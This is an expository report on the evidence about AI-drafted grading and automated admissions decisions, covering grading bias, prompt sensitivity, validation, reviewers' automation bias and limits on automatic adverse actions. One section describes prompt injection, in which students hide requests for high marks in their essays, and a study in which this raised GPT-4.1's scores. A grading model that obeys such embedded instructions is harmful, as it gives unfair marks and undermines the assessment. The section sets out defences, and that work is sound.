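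In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each answer with grammar errors, in informal language and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all the versions from 1 to 10, with instructions to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

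| Change to the essays | Points lost, LLaMA | Points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six differences were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, the penalties were mostly close to zero, probably because an answer such as x = 4 is easy to recognise in any style.

The researchers wrote all the answers themselves, and it's hard to turn an essay into slang without changing the argument at all. Both models were more than a year old at the time, and newer ones may follow the instruction better. But the test is easy to repeat, and it shows why an institution can't assume that a model ignores style just because the prompt tells it to.

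### How results depend on the model, prompt and institution

Sapkota and Murshed tested two prompts on the mathematics exam described in the previous section. The strict prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification. The lenient one also allowed credit for valid ideas with imperfect notation. The six models were Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and 5.5 Thinking, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.

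The lenient prompt reduced the average error for every model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the error in the exam total fell from 12.7 to 8.0 points. But the correlation between its totals and the human ones also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, so its marks were closer to the right level but separated strong students from weak ones less well. On single questions, the best models matched the human score exactly only 22% of the time.

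The study was small, and the exam had only seven questions. Sapkota and Murshed added the lenient prompt after they noticed that the strict one was too harsh. That is a sensible way to improve a prompt, but they would need a new set of exams to show that the improvement holds beyond this one.

Corsi and colleagues ran a much larger test with 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and Nottingham. They tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments, chose the best one for each model and tested it on the rest. The best quadratic weighted kappa was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. No model was best at all three universities. Differences in the mix of grades explained only about an eighth of the gap in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan.

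The choice of prompt mattered a lot for Gemini and hardly at all for GPT. Surprisingly, including the full rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points and didn't help the other models. The best prompts for Claude and Gemini contained no rubric. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants a rubric line cited for each score. An institution should still include the rubric, because it can't justify a mark to a student with criteria that the model never received. It then needs to test the model with the rubric in the prompt.

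All three models also avoided high and low marks. When human marks for two assignments differed by ten points, the models' marks differed by only about three. On average, the models gave almost 12 points too many to work that people had marked below 50 out of 100, and about 12 too few to first-class work, marked 70 or above. Telling the models to use more of the scale didn't make any of them more accurate.

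Adding a second model as a check won't solve this. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. They agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers.

### Instructions hidden in student work

A language model receives the grading instructions and the student's work as text, and it can mistake part of the work for an instruction. A student can exploit this by adding a request for a high mark, perhaps in white text or in a part of the file that doesn't appear on the page. Application essays and letters of recommendation carry the same risk.

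Karjus and colleagues added one such sentence to 100 essays and had GPT-4.1 score them again. Every essay gained at least 2 points out of 27. The average gain was 6.4 points and the largest was 16. The basic prompt already used quotation marks to separate the essay from the instructions, but they evidently didn't prevent the added sentence from raising the scores.

The main defence is to treat everything a student submits as data. The system keeps the work separate from the grading instructions, which state that nothing in the work can change the task, the rubric or the format of the answer. Karjus and colleagues recommend a rule of this kind but didn't test it, and a model may still fail to follow it.

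A person who reads the essay will probably notice a visible instruction to the grading model, but not one in white letters. Software can compare the text in the file with the text visible on the page and flag any difference. The system should also limit what a successful attack could achieve. The grading model needs to return only scores, passages and comments, so it shouldn't be able to send messages, open other students' files or change records.

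A flag shouldn't lower the score automatically, because a student might quote such an instruction in an essay about computer security, or hidden text might come from a template. A person should look at the file, and the model can score the visible text again in a new session.

### Validation before use

Before anyone relies on the drafts, an institution should test the system on its own scripts, taken from the same kind of assignment and year group as the work it will assess. In the Estonian trial, GPT-4.1 scored 9th-grade essays an average of 1.7 points above the human markers and 12th-grade essays 4.7 points above, although the two rubrics were very similar. A school that had tested it only on the younger students would have badly underestimated how much it over-scored the older ones. The test scripts must also be separate from those used to write the prompt.

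At least two people should mark each test script independently. Corsi and colleagues had only one final human mark per assignment, so they couldn't measure how much of the disagreement came from the human markers. Karjus and colleagues had two markers and could check whether the model's total fell between the lower and higher human scores, added up across the criteria. By their own figures, only 36% to 68% of the totals did, depending on the model and year group, although they conclude that model scores always stay within the human range.

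The results should be broken down by mark as well as by group, because errors on weak and strong work can go in opposite directions. Some errors are easy to reduce. In the British study, adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks cut its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. Stretching the marks to restore their normal spread didn't help, because it enlarged the individual errors too.

To test for unfair treatment, an institution can compare errors for groups such as second-language writers, if it has enough scripts from each. It can also rewrite a few essays in different styles, as Jadhav and colleagues did. They could detect a penalty of 0.3 points with only 20 essay questions because they compared each essay with its own rewritten version.

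Validating a model takes about 67 hours if two people each spend ten minutes on each of 200 essays. Marking every essay once in a course with 60 students takes only ten hours, so validating a model just for that course would rarely be worthwhile. It makes more sense for an exam board or a large department, which can use the validated model on thousands of scripts.

The institution also has to repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes, even if the change looks like an improvement. Corsi and colleagues point out that providers can update a model without telling customers. An institution should therefore use a fixed version of the model if the provider offers one. If not, it can have the model rescore the same set of already marked scripts before each marking period, and stop using the drafts if the error exceeds a limit set in advance.

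## Whether the named person catches the model's errors

Testing a model on an institution's own scripts shows roughly how often its drafts are wrong, but the named decision-maker still has to notice which ones. That person usually knows the subject well. In experiments, people with such knowledge correct some errors, miss others, and sometimes reject correct advice.

### An obvious error that teachers only partly corrected

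In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (PNAS Nexus, June 2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise with a clearly wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The exercise was in the teacher's own subject and had five answers, with a list stating which were correct. The 5 was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the exercise deserved an 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and it deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithm. They assigned teachers to the different conditions at random.

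The teachers then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved. The researchers measured the error that remained:

$$\text{gap} = |\text{teacher's mark} - \text{fair mark}|$$

A teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it had a gap of 0.

| The proposed 5 was | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.386 | 1.586 |
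| Too lenient | 2 | about 1.9 | about 1.8 |

Goulas and colleagues report that the gap for harsh marks was 22% larger under the AI label. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.2 points, or 14%. The 22% comes from a regression estimate of 0.302 points, which adjusts for teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the AI label probably made teachers correct harsh marks less, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

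For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. But the confidence interval is wide, from about −0.6 to 0.4, so this result alone doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In an analysis of both versions together, the label's effect depended significantly on whether the marks were too harsh or too lenient, which is better evidence that the two effects differ.

Teachers left much of the error in place whether the mark was labelled as the AI's or a colleague's, and this matters more than the effect of the label. Even when they thought a colleague had given the 5, their own marks were off by an average of 1.4 points when the 5 was too harsh and 1.9 when it was too lenient. Second marking by people may have the same problem if the second marker can see the first mark.

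It's unclear how much of the gap was due to anchoring, because no group marked the exercise without seeing the 5. A teacher might give a 4 to work that deserves a 2 because she thinks a 2 would discourage the student. In their comments at the end, some teachers said grading should take illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account.

### Why teachers accepted harsh marks from an algorithm

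After marking, the teachers rated the source of the 5 on its intent, ability, responsibility and fairness, and on how well they understood its reasoning. Goulas and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect each rating explained. For harsh marks, they attribute 0.218 points of the 0.300-point effect, or 73%, to perceived ability, and 0.143 points, or 47%, to perceived responsibility. The shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed each perception separately and they overlap. Intent, fairness and how well the teachers understood the reasoning did not explain a significant part of the effect.

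For lenient marks, all five perceptions had significant effects in the opposite direction, from −0.138 to −0.302 points. According to the researchers, teachers thought less of the algorithm than of a colleague and therefore corrected its generous marks more fully. On this account, teachers see an algorithm as competent when it marks strictly and careless when it marks generously.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Teachers gave their ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying that choice. The paper is also inconsistent. In its mediation analysis, teachers with harsh marks considered the AI more able than a colleague, but in its descriptive results, teachers rated the colleague higher in both versions. The main result doesn't depend on either claim.

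The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers younger than 51, those with a postgraduate degree, humanities teachers and those who felt confident with technology, with estimates between 0.44 and 0.53 points. The effect was small and not significant for older teachers, science and mathematics teachers and those less confident with technology. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that staff who are comfortable with technology make better reviewers.

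Each teacher marked only one exercise, the proposed mark was always three points off, and no real student's grade depended on the result. The typical teacher spent about seven minutes on the whole survey. Reviewing a real essay is harder, since no list tells the reviewer which parts are correct. Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity, fatigue and time pressure could make teachers rely on the AI more or prompt them to think more independently. The results therefore can't predict how many errors an examiner would miss in 200 essays, but they show that experts sometimes correct only part of an obvious error, even with the evidence next to it.

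### A percentage that changed how teachers read

A number shown to a grader can affect the mark even when it isn't a suggested mark. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* (Du, Liu and Xian, 2026), 214 university teachers graded the same Chinese course paper about online education. Before reading it, each teacher saw a fictitious report that put the AI-written share of the text at either 7% or 87%. Half of the teachers also saw four ordinary, formulaic sentences in red, with wording that suggested checking them. The table shows the average score out of 100.

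| Report | No red sentences | Red sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 7% AI | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| 87% AI | 60.6 | 51.6 |

The same paper scored almost 22 points lower with the most alarming report than with the mildest. Red sentences made no significant difference to the score when the percentage was low, but lowered the score by nine points when the percentage was high. Teachers seem to have become suspicious when they saw a high percentage, and then to have seen the red sentences as proof.

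Some of this drop may be a deliberate penalty for suspected cheating rather than anchoring. But such a penalty can't easily explain why the rating for logical structure also fell, from 4.5 to 2.9 out of 7, since an argument is equally logical whoever wrote it. The experiment used only one paper. It also compared two extremes, 7% and 87%, and reports in the middle of the range may have much less influence.

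Teachers who saw the high percentage were also more inclined to ask the student to explain how they had written the paper. It is reasonable to respond to a suspicion that way, but not by lowering the mark for logic. A department that uses such software should keep the software's report away from whoever marks the work. If there is a case to answer, the misconduct panel can look at the report later, ideally after reading the essay.

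### When written reasons make errors harder to catch

An AI's reasons should help a reviewer check its draft, but they can also make a wrong draft more convincing. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort. Participants worked without help in some rounds and saw GPT-4's verdict in others, either alone or with written reasons, highlights of the relevant words, or both. The researchers chose the tasks so that the AI was right on 16 of every 20.

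| Group and help | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, none | 52% | 25% | 70% |
| Tutors, verdict only | 66% | 21% | 70% |
| Tutors, verdict and highlights | 65% | 20% | 71% |
| Tutors, verdict and reasons | 75% | 16% | 73% |
| Others, none | 54% | 22% | 71% |
| Others, verdict only | 76% | 13% | 74% |
| Others, verdict and highlights | 79% | 10% | 76% |
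| Others, verdict and reasons | 80% | 12% | 75% |

The rows with no help cover the same kinds of task, including those the AI would have got wrong. People working alone got about half of those wrong, so those tasks were probably hard for everyone. Tutors who saw the AI's verdict and reasons got three quarters of them wrong.

Across both groups, written reasons led people to follow a significantly larger share of both the wrong and the correct verdicts. These effects largely cancelled out, and neither reasons nor highlights significantly improved accuracy. Participants spent about six or seven seconds on a task when they saw only a verdict and 10 to 13 seconds when they saw an explanation.

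Judging a sentence of praise is much quicker and simpler than grading an essay, so these percentages may not carry over. The tutors were also only 22 years old on average. Still, the results support a draft that shows the student's own words and the rubric line rather than a persuasive paragraph, since highlights at least didn't significantly increase the number of wrong verdicts people followed.

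Drafts with reasons can also improve marking. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), expert graders who saw a language model's scores and explanations raised their average quadratic weighted kappa from 0.71 to 0.77, compared with 0.73 for the automated scoring system alone. Novices with help reached 0.66, which wasn't significantly different from the experts without it. However, average agreement can rise even if graders accept every mistake the model makes, as long as most of its drafts are good, so the average doesn't show whether graders would correct a bad draft for a particular student.

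*How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a planned, registered trial that may test more directly how an AI's reasons affect grading. About 1,500 teachers would grade short pieces of work with no AI suggestion, with a suggested grade, or with the same grade plus some context and a one-sentence reason. Some suggestions would be wrong, so the trial could show whether reasons help teachers tell good advice from bad.

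*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a planned trial in which 3,000 teachers would mark real handwritten work under different student names. A third would have no AI, a third an ordinary chatbot, and a third an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. The harsh assistant would test whether teachers also defer to harsh assessments when they can ask the AI questions. The registry entries for the two trials, dated October 2025 and January 2026, list no results.

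### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also make a correct draft worse. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, tutors with AI help were less likely than the other participants to follow wrong verdicts, but they rejected correct ones more often. Both groups were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time.

Suppose that a share $e$ of the drafts is wrong. The reviewer corrects a share $c$ of the wrong drafts and spoils a share $f$ of the correct ones. The error rate after review is

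$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

Review reduces errors only if $ec > (1-e)f$, where $e$ is the share of drafts that are wrong, $c$ is the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and $f$ is the share of correct drafts that she makes wrong. If 10% of drafts are wrong and she corrects half of them but introduces errors into 3% of the correct ones, the error rate falls from 10% to 7.7%. If she introduces errors into 6% instead, it rises to 10.4%. As the model becomes more accurate, the same $f$ produces more new errors because there are more correct drafts to change.

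People may reject good advice because they have seen the software make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had participants use application data to forecast how well MBA students would do. People who had seen a statistical model make errors were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat human forecasters. An admissions reader who remembers one absurd draft might ignore later drafts that are good.

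*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Combinations tended to do worse when the task was to make a decision, as it is in grading. They did better when people alone were more accurate than the AI. An institution should therefore compare its model with its own markers before assuming that a marker with an AI draft will outperform either alone.

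Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that an accurate model should mark alone, and ask who would then be accountable for errors. Even if a model is accurate on average, a student may still be entitled to a decision by a person, and nobody may notice if the model starts to fail on a new kind of question. But average accuracy matters to students, and an institution shouldn't claim that human review makes marks more accurate without checking that it does.

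In the Washington State pilot, Tian and colleagues found that classroom teachers didn't treat the AI's output as final and often questioned its scores. But these teachers had volunteered and worked with their own students, so it's unclear whether a paid examiner with 300 scripts from strangers would be as careful.

### What the named decision-maker needs

A reviewer needs enough subject knowledge to mark the work without a draft. Otherwise she can check only whether the draft sounds sensible, not whether it is right. This knowledge can fade if staff mostly confirm drafts, and Williamson lists the loss of marking expertise among the risks of using AI. A department could prevent this loss by having every reviewer regularly mark some work without AI.

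The reviewer also has to read the student's original work, including scans and attachments. *Using AI with confidence*, a guide by the English awarding body NCFE for schools and colleges that mark their own students' work, requires assessors to review every submission in full. NCFE admits that this may reduce the time AI saves. The rule is better than a vague promise of human oversight, but it doesn't say how long a review should take.

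At 240 words a minute, a 650-word essay takes about two minutes and 40 seconds to read. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on it can read about 80 words. If she reads the whole essay and takes another three minutes to check the scores, 60 essays fill most of a working day. An institution that expects her to review 300 in that time makes it impossible for her to read them all in full.

She also needs the authority to depart from the draft, including by setting it aside and marking from scratch, and to report any question on which the model keeps making the same mistake. NCFE requires schools and colleges to explain how staff should resolve disagreements with the AI and whom they can turn to. Without this guidance, a junior assistant may keep a score she thinks is wrong because she assumes someone senior has approved the software.

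The reviewer shouldn't face a penalty for changing a draft either. A manager might ask why she changed so many scores, but the penalty is often just extra work. If accepting a draft takes one click and changing it takes two minutes of form-filling, a reviewer who changes 20 out of 100 drafts works about 40 minutes longer than one who changes none. A target for the number of changes would be just as harmful, because it would reward her for changing good drafts.

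### Blame without control

The strongest criticism of naming a decision-maker is that it may mainly protect everyone else from blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents with automated systems, such as the crash of Air France Flight 447. Elish argues that a human operator with little real control can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

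This could easily happen in an admissions office. A reader has a minute for each drafted assessment and confirms 400 in a day. The reader rejects one applicant because the model missed a page of her transcript. The log contains the reader's name, but not the names of the people who chose the model, set the reader's workload and designed the screen. The university can truthfully say that a person decided, and blame that person for being careless.

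In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect. He argues that requiring human oversight can then make things worse by legitimizing a system that nobody should be using. He wants institutions to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit both to public review before they adopt the system.

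One reply is that removing the name wouldn't give the reviewer more control and would leave the student with nobody to ask about the decision. Accountability can also make people more careful. In an experiment with simulated flights, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people followed an automated aid's mistakes less often when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants had the information to check the aid, so the result doesn't justify blaming a reader who has no time to open the file.

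Another reply is that imperfect review can still be worthwhile. The Greek teachers removed roughly half of the error in harsh marks, while issuing the 5 without review would have removed none. Green could answer that an institution might never have used the algorithm without a reviewer to make it look safe. Which argument applies depends on what the institution would otherwise do. A school that would have marked every essay carefully by hand loses more from weak review than one that would have used the model alone.

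It would be fairer to hold the named person responsible for her judgement on the case and the institution responsible for the model, the workload and the design of the system. NCFE's rules go some way towards this by requiring the school or college to train assessors and monitor the AI for errors and bias, though they still hold assessors fully accountable for their marks. Green's demand for evidence is also reasonable, since the institution chose the arrangement and the student had no say in it.

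### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Of the ways to help people catch the model's errors, having them judge before they see its output has the best evidence. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers chose a teaching plan for a classroom scenario and a reason for it. Some chose before seeing an AI recommendation, and others saw the recommendation first. When the recommendation was misleading, those who chose first were more accurate and less likely to copy it, while those who saw it first did worse than a group without AI. With a good recommendation, both groups did better than the group without AI.

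So judging first protected the trainees against bad advice, and they still benefited from good advice. People who judge first may not always get that benefit. The evaluators in the Ghanaian hiring trial mostly kept their first grade even when GPT-4 disagreed, and may have ignored some useful corrections. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that incorrect advice also affected people's judgements of defendants. Participants saw a supposed AI's advice either before or after giving their own judgement.

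Hiding the model's score until the person has read the work is a weaker version of the same idea. The score can't influence the first reading, but the person still sees it before settling on a mark. The software also can't verify that someone has read an essay rather than scrolled to the end. It seems better to reveal the model's score only after the person has entered their own.

Hiding the AI's draft until the grader has finished can work in a real course. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), teaching assistants received AI-drafted feedback this way on four written assignments over a semester. The experiment was about feedback rather than marks, so it doesn't show whether hiding the draft made the grades more accurate.

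In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of slowing people down. Participants had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. Overall, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but people tended to like the most effective ones least. Staff under pressure will look for ways around these steps, for example by entering a random score to see the model's score.

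Many systems require a written reason only when a reviewer changes a score, which makes agreeing easier. Requiring a reason for agreement as well would remove this difference. But a reviewer can give a reason without having thought independently. The trainee teachers who saw misleading advice first were also more likely to repeat it in the reason they gave. A reviewer could also paraphrase the draft, and after 50 essays she might paste the same sentence each time. Reasons are therefore more useful if she writes them before she sees the draft, and a short note on the passage that decided the score is probably enough.

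The case for limiting caseloads rests mostly on arithmetic and on research from other fields. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed studies from areas such as aviation and found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. The right limit for essays is unknown. To find it, an institution could vary the time per essay and when graders see the draft. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) used this kind of design with people writing essays with a language model's help. Until someone tests this with graders, a limit should at least leave them enough time to read every essay in full.

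Training is the most popular remedy, but the evidence for it is disappointing. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training or instructions can't prevent it. Goulas and colleagues recommend training teachers to audit AI grades, but their experiment didn't test this. Warning reviewers that AI makes mistakes probably achieves little, because most of them already know. Practice with the model they will use seems more promising. Reviewers could mark scripts whose correct scores are known, see which errors they missed, and learn, for example, that the model gives weak essays too many points.

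## Limiting automatic action to favourable or neutral steps

Since reviewers miss some of a model's errors, an institution also has to decide what the system may do before anyone looks at a case. A simple rule is to let software act alone only when the action helps the student or leaves their position unchanged. It may confirm that an applicant meets a published requirement, advance a student to the next stage, request a missing document or send work for another reading. Under this rule, only a person may reject an applicant, fail a student, lower a grade or accuse someone of misconduct.

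Whether an automatic step is favourable, neutral or adverse depends on how it compares with ordinary human handling of the case. An automatic rejection is adverse even if staff would probably have rejected the applicant too, because the applicant loses the chance of a different decision.

Automatic offers fall under the EU AI Act, and automatic marks fall under Ofqual's rules, even when they favour the student.

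### Why the direction of an error matters

A wrong rejection can cost a student a year or a career. A wrong offer usually does the student less harm, since they can decline it. To see what this means for staff time, suppose that a share $e$ of the automatic actions is wrong and a reviewer would catch a share $c$ of the errors. Let $H$ be the harm from one error, measured in the staff time that the institution would spend to prevent it. Checking one case is then worth up to

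$$e \times c \times H$$

Suppose 2% of actions are wrong and the reviewer catches half of the errors, so that one check in 100 prevents an error. If the institution would spend ten hours to prevent a wrong rejection, checking each rejection is worth up to six minutes. If it would spend only one hour to prevent a wrong offer, checking each offer is worth up to 36 seconds, which is too short for a proper review.

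These values are judgements, and sometimes a wrongly favourable decision is worse than a wrongly unfavourable one. A nursing student who wrongly passes an exam on drug doses could harm patients, so a college shouldn't let software pass students on that exam just because a pass is favourable to them.

Evidence from health insurance suggests that appeals would correct few wrong rejections. In InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*, state senator Josh Becker says that American insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that patients appealed fewer than 0.2% of them. Many of the denials were probably correct or involved too little money to be worth appealing. But a rejected applicant may also not appeal because they assume that the university was right or don't know that software made the decision.

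Students rarely appeal against errors in their favour, so the errors this rule allows are the least likely to be discovered, and the institution has to look for them itself.

A person who handles adverse cases should also start without a machine's proposal to reject. The Greek teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought it came from an algorithm, so a reviewer who sees "reject" may give the applicant less protection than the rule is meant to provide.

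### Sorting common actions

| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Request a missing transcript | Neutral if the file stays open | Staff would ask for it too |
| Tell a student that she may qualify for a grant | Favourable | She can ignore the message |
| Offer a place to everyone above a published grade | Favourable if there are enough places | Other applicants keep the same chance |
| Move a student who has passed every course into the next year | Favourable | People have already settled the marks |
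| Correct an addition error that lowered a total | Favourable | The marker's judgement doesn't change |
| Send an essay for another reading | Neutral if errors in both directions prompt one | The mark can go up or down |
| Put a student in remedial mathematics | Adverse | The course costs time and often money |
| Deduct marks for late work | Adverse | The student may have an extension that the system doesn't know about |
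| Label an application "low priority" | Adverse | Staff may read it late, quickly or never |
| Withhold a result | Adverse | The student may miss a deadline that depends on it |
| Open a misconduct case | Adverse | The student has to defend herself |

Whether a step is favourable, neutral or adverse often depends on what happens next. A request for a transcript is neutral, but if the system closes the file when no transcript arrives within 14 days, it has rejected the applicant. The applicant may even have already submitted the transcript in a scan that the software couldn't read.

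Course placement is hard to classify as favourable or neutral because neither the higher nor the lower course is better for every student. A student who hasn't learned enough algebra may fail if software places her in calculus. The system could offer students the higher course and let them refuse it, but leave placement in the lower course to a teacher.

A strict reading of the rule also forbids the automatic late penalties that some universities use. Staff can check for an extension in a moment, and a wrong deduction can leave a student with a lower grade, so there is good reason to require the check, even if it may seem excessive for penalties that follow a fixed policy people agreed on in advance.

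### Direct admissions in the United States

Under *direct admissions*, a college or state uses existing data, such as school grades, to offer students places before they apply. Idaho started the first statewide programme in 2015, and about 15 states now have one, according to the UW–Madison School of Education.

Minnesota's programme sends nobody a rejection. Salasek, Robinson and Krager-Constantine (2026), in *Direct Admissions Report*, explain that school counsellors put each student in one of five tiers by average grade. The state then sends the student a list of 28 to 55 colleges that have agreed to admit them. In 2024–25, about a quarter of the roughly 31,000 final-year students in the programme asked for a place at at least one of these colleges. A student can still apply to a college that isn't on her list, although a short list might discourage her from trying.

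California State University follows the rule even more closely. In a pilot in Riverside County, students qualified if they had taken certain courses and had a grade average of at least 2.5 out of 4. Burkander and Pileggi (2026) report in *Great Admissions Redesign Implementation and Outcomes Profile* that staff contacted borderline students individually and reviewed their applications. Six campuses with more applicants than places did not take part. A favourable message could still do harm. Some school districts wrongly told parents that their children had already been admitted and didn't need to apply.

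The best evidence on the effects comes from a randomised trial, *Experimental Evidence on "Direct Admissions" from Four States* (Odle and Delaney, 2025). Six universities each chose a grade average at which a student would easily qualify. Of about 31,500 students above these thresholds, a random half received an acceptance letter by email in January 2022. They could claim the place with a short form, without essays or a fee. The letters made students 2.7 percentage points, or 12%, more likely to apply to any college, and almost twice as likely to apply to the one that had admitted them. The letters had no significant effect on whether students enrolled.

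One reason may be that most of these students were going to college anyway. Duffy (2025), in *Admissions Redesigns*, notes that about 86% of all students in the trial enrolled somewhere. An earlier, non-randomised study of Idaho by Odle and Delaney did find that first-time enrolment rose by 4% to 8% per campus, but the gains were mostly at two-year colleges that admit everyone, with little or no effect on low-income students.

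Early figures from California look better than the trial's. Commitments from Riverside County rose by 43% in a year, according to IHEP's *Direct Admissions Expands College Opportunity in California*. But the rise could have other causes, and students who commit may not enrol. San Francisco State University received 311 more applications from the county and enrolled 11 more students, The LA Local reports.

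Automatic offers therefore seem to encourage applications without raising enrolment much. They also carry little risk for other applicants in these settings. The universities in the trial accepted 60% to 90% of applicants, so an offer to one student rarely took a place from another.

### Visas and medical care

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses models to process visitor visa applications. It began in 2018 with online applications from China and India and added a model for all other countries in January 2022, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*. The models sort the files and automatically approve the eligibility part of some straightforward applications. These include applications from certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa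 Applications* (2022).

After an automatic approval, an officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*. In its announcement, IRCC (2022) says that only an officer can refuse an application and that the system never recommends refusal. This is stricter than only requiring a person to approve each refusal, because the officer has no negative recommendation to agree with.

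The sorting can still affect people whom the model doesn't approve. Their files go to officers according to complexity, and an officer may be able to guess that the model didn't classify a file as routine. Applicants who face a refusal, a long delay or a request for more documents often can't tell whether automated sorting played any part, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. The article describes a University of Toronto study that compared IRCC's assessment of its system with thousands of Reddit posts. People who post about their visas are probably more frustrated than most applicants, so the posts can't show how common such problems are.

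Approving people because Canada approved them before also favours those who have travelled. A university would do something similar if it automatically cleared applicants from schools it already knew well.

California applies the same idea to health insurance. Under Senate Bill 1120, passed in 2024, AI tools may not "deny, delay or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, according to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*. Only a licensed physician or a health professional competent in the relevant clinical issues may decide that care isn't necessary. The California Legislature's *California SB 1120* (2024) applies a similar rule to an insurer's ordinary staff, who may approve a doctor's request but may not deny or modify it.

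For a university, the most useful word in this law is "delay", because a patient who waits three months for a scan has been harmed even if the insurer eventually approves it. The law also reserves refusals for people with relevant expertise, so an equivalent rule for exams would let only a qualified examiner fail a student.

None of these precedents shows that the rule works where people compete for a fixed number of places. Canada can grant one more visitor visa without refusing someone else, an insurer can pay for one more scan, and most colleges that use direct admissions have room for more students.

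### England's 2020 grades

In 2020, England's exam system first lowered grades automatically, then switched to allowing only increases. It used a statistical model rather than AI in today's sense, but the same questions apply.

The government cancelled the summer exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual then asked schools for the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject and the student's rank within the school in that subject. Teachers were generally optimistic. At A level, the exams that many applicants to English universities take at about 18, their grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% to 13.9%, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

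The model predicted how many students at each school would get each grade in a subject. It started from the school's past results and adjusted them for how well this year's students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned the grades in rank order. In a simplified example, a teacher proposes an A for eight of 20 students, but the model predicts only four. The first four in the ranking keep their A and the next four get a B. Nobody involved in the adjustment reads the students' essays, so the fifth student gets a B even if their essays were excellent all year.

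No model could predict grades reliably for very small groups, so students in those groups kept their teachers' grades. According to figures in Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), about 8% of A-level entries at independent schools were in such groups, compared with 0.6% at sixth-form colleges. Under the model, the share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points at independent schools and 0.2 at sixth-form colleges. Ofqual attributes such differences mainly to the small groups and found no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged students overall. But leaving some students' generous grades alone was clearly not neutral when the model was lowering others' grades.

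Students got their results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of A-level grades, raised 2.2% and left the rest unchanged. On 17 August, after a public outcry, students learned that they would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

| A-level result | Change in share of A and above since 2019 |
|---|---|
| Model's grades | +2.4 points |
| Higher of the two grades | +12.9 points |

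Taking the higher of two grades raises results even when both are right on average. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the higher grade is on average $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$, above the grade the student deserves. In England, the teachers' optimism mattered much more than this effect, because 97.8% of the final grades were the teachers' grades.

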